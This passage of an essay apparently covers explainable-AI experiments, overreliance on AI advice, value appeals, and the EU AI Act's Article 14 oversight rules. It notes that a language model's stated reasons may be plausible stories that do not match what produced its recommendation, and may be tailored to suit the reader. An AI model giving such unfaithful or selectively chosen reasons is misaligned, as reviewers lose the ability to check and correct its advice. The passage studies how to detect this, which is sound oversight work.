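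Specialists can often check an explanation quickly because they know what to look for. In an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), physicians diagnosed radiology cases with the help of a language model. They did 7.2% better with step-by-step explanations than with no explanation (p = 0.040), and 9.7% better than with a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions. The differential diagnosis therefore seems to have been no better than no explanation. The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helped physicians correct the model's errors.

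*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a smaller gain among 76 dermatologists, whose average accuracy rose from 79.9% with plain AI advice to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). But only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Explanations can also improve people's skills, which reviewers need to disagree with an AI for good reasons. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, studied 628 people who recommended physical exercises for someone else. Ordinary explanations listed reasons for the AI's choice, while contrastive explanations gave reasons why it was better than another option the person likely had in mind.

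The software predicted what a typical person would choose, compared that exercise with the AI's choice, and explained only the differences that mattered. For example, both exercises might suit someone's abilities and equipment, but one might be better for building muscle. The study had five groups:

| Group | What the AI provided |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| Ordinary explanation | Reasons for its choice |
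| Predicted contrast | Why its choice was better than the one people were likely to make |
| Random contrast | Why its choice was better than a randomly selected one |
| Contrast after a first answer | Why its choice was better than the participant's own |

People who read the predicted contrasts became better at the task themselves than people who read ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. They also learned more than people who read random contrasts, though this difference was only marginally significant. Contrasting the AI's choice with the participant's own first answer produced about as much learning but left people feeling less competent and less in control. The study measured only short-term learning and does not show that contrastive explanations help people catch a wrong recommendation.

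For the parent, a contrastive explanation might be "Both jobs help you look after your children. The new job pays more, but your current one gives you more time, and you've told me you aren't short of money." This shows the parent what they would give up, which a simple appeal to benevolence can hide.

People do not always prefer the explanations that help them decide well. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared explanations of software that predicts the outcomes of business processes. Counterfactual explanations improved people's performance, but people found rule-based explanations more satisfying and easier to understand. There were also signs that explanations based on important features made people agree less often with an inaccurate AI, which would be useful for someone checking its advice.

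*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a system that presents evidence for each option instead of recommending one. People did not make better decisions with it than with other AI support or no AI, and they took longer than people who had no AI or only a recommendation.

### What carries over to appeals to values

An explanation helps a reviewer tell good advice from bad only if it is more convincing when the advice is good. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and a reviewer finds its explanations convincing in 80% of the cases where it is right. How much the reviewer learns depends on how often the explanations are convincing when the AI is wrong:

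| Explanations that convince when the AI is wrong | Chance that the AI is right after a convincing explanation | Chance that the AI is right after an unconvincing one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 76% | 54% |
| 40% | 82% | 44% |

In the first row, the explanation doesn't help the reviewer judge whether the AI is right. The second figure in the last row, for example, is (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.44.

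Value appeals are probably close to the first row, because a chatbot can appeal to the same value to support either option. A value appeal therefore gives a reviewer little reason to accept the advice unless it comes with facts that would be different if the advice were bad.

Value appeals may not increase reliance as much as other explanations do. Most of the experiments in this section gave people unfamiliar tasks, such as judging moles, where they had good reason to defer. People know more about their own priorities, so they may have less reason to defer when a recommendation appeals to their values. The experiments on moral advice also suggest that a recommendation can influence people even when adding a reason makes no difference. If so, removing the value appeal would do little to protect reviewers. Asking them to record their own view before they see the recommendation could do more,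 although it risks anchoring them to that view.

### Does the stated value match the behaviour?

A reviewer also needs to know whether a stated value produced the recommendation or only justifies it. Lane and colleagues argue that a language model produces both its recommendation and its reasons by predicting text, so the reasons are plausible stories that don't reveal its inner workings. Tests by Mayne and colleagues suggest that such reasons can still be informative about a model's behaviour, though not always.

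A reviewer who handles many cases can check this with a test like Rastogi's. The reviewer changes a fact that the stated value depends on, such as whether the children still live at home, then separately changes an irrelevant fact and compares the two results.

Suppose a reviewer tries the relevant change in 50 cases and an irrelevant one in another 50. The recommendation changes in 20 of the first group (40%) and five of the second (10%). The difference is 30 points, with a 95% interval from about 14 to 46, so the fact behind the stated value apparently affected the recommendation. Equal rates would suggest that the fact had little effect, but they would not prove the stated value false, because a long commute might have been enough to justify the same advice even without children at home.

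Some software gives reasons that match its decisions by design. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that suggests changes to hospital shifts. The system gives each schedule a penalty score for having too many or too few staff and for breaking rules, then looks for changes that lower the score. The explanation names the part of the penalty that the change reduces most, such as "reduction of overstaffing". A planner can check the explanation against the schedule.

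In a test, nurses and shift planners liked these explanations, but the explanations did not significantly affect whether they accepted the advice. A faithful reason may therefore help people check advice even if it doesn't persuade them. An adviser could treat values similarly by scoring each option on the client's priorities and reporting which score decided the recommendation. A client who disagreed would then know which score to dispute.

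### What a reviewer can still check

Even when a decision has no correct answer, a reviewer can find errors in the advice. These are some of the checks that a careers counsellor could make if the chatbot told a client to turn down the promotion for the children's sake:

| Part of the advice | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Facts | Does the present job really end at five? |
| Forecast | Is the senior post likely to open next year? |
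| Link to the value | Would the new job actually take away the evenings? |
| The other option | How could taking the job help the children? |
| Priorities | Did the client say that evenings matter more than money? |
| Selection | Did the chatbot leave out a reason that points the other way? |

The question about the other option is useful because a value appeal usually presents only one side. If benevolence supports both options equally well, the client can't use it to choose between them and has to compare the consequences. The question about priorities works best if the client writes down their priorities before reading the advice. Otherwise the advice may influence which value the client puts first, as conversations with chatbots did in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

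Reviewers should also know whether the system chose its reasons to suit the reader. Most participants in the experiment by Yang and colleagues wanted to be told this. A counsellor could then ask for the explanation the system would have given someone with different values. If the recommendation stays the same and only the reason changes, the stated value was probably not decisive.

These checks take time, and a counsellor with dozens of cases a day may skip them. Buçinca and colleagues note that methods for making people think harder about AI advice often slow them down or make the system less pleasant to use. It may be more realistic to save the full set of checks for decisions that are hard to reverse and cases where the reviewer's first answer differed from the AI's.

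### What Article 14 asks about overreliance

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems that help employers decide whom to hire or promote, or help lenders assess creditworthiness. A chatbot that advises a parent about a promotion would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that advises the parent's employer on whether to offer it normally would.

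The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. The version passed in 2024 applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Anyone who has to comply can check the current date in the latest consolidated text.

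Article 14 mentions tools for interpreting a system's output as one way to support oversight. The experiments on skin lesions and innovation proposals suggest that written explanations, which might seem to be such tools, can increase the overreliance that the article warns about. Reviewers may rely too much on AI advice even when they are aware of this risk, and the article sets no limit on how often they may accept wrong advice.

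A provider could measure the problem by planting errors that reviewers should catch, such as recommendations that contradict a client's written priorities. Only some reviewers would see an appeal to a value alongside them. If reviewers catch 40% of the errors without the appeal and 30% with it, the provider would need about 350 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
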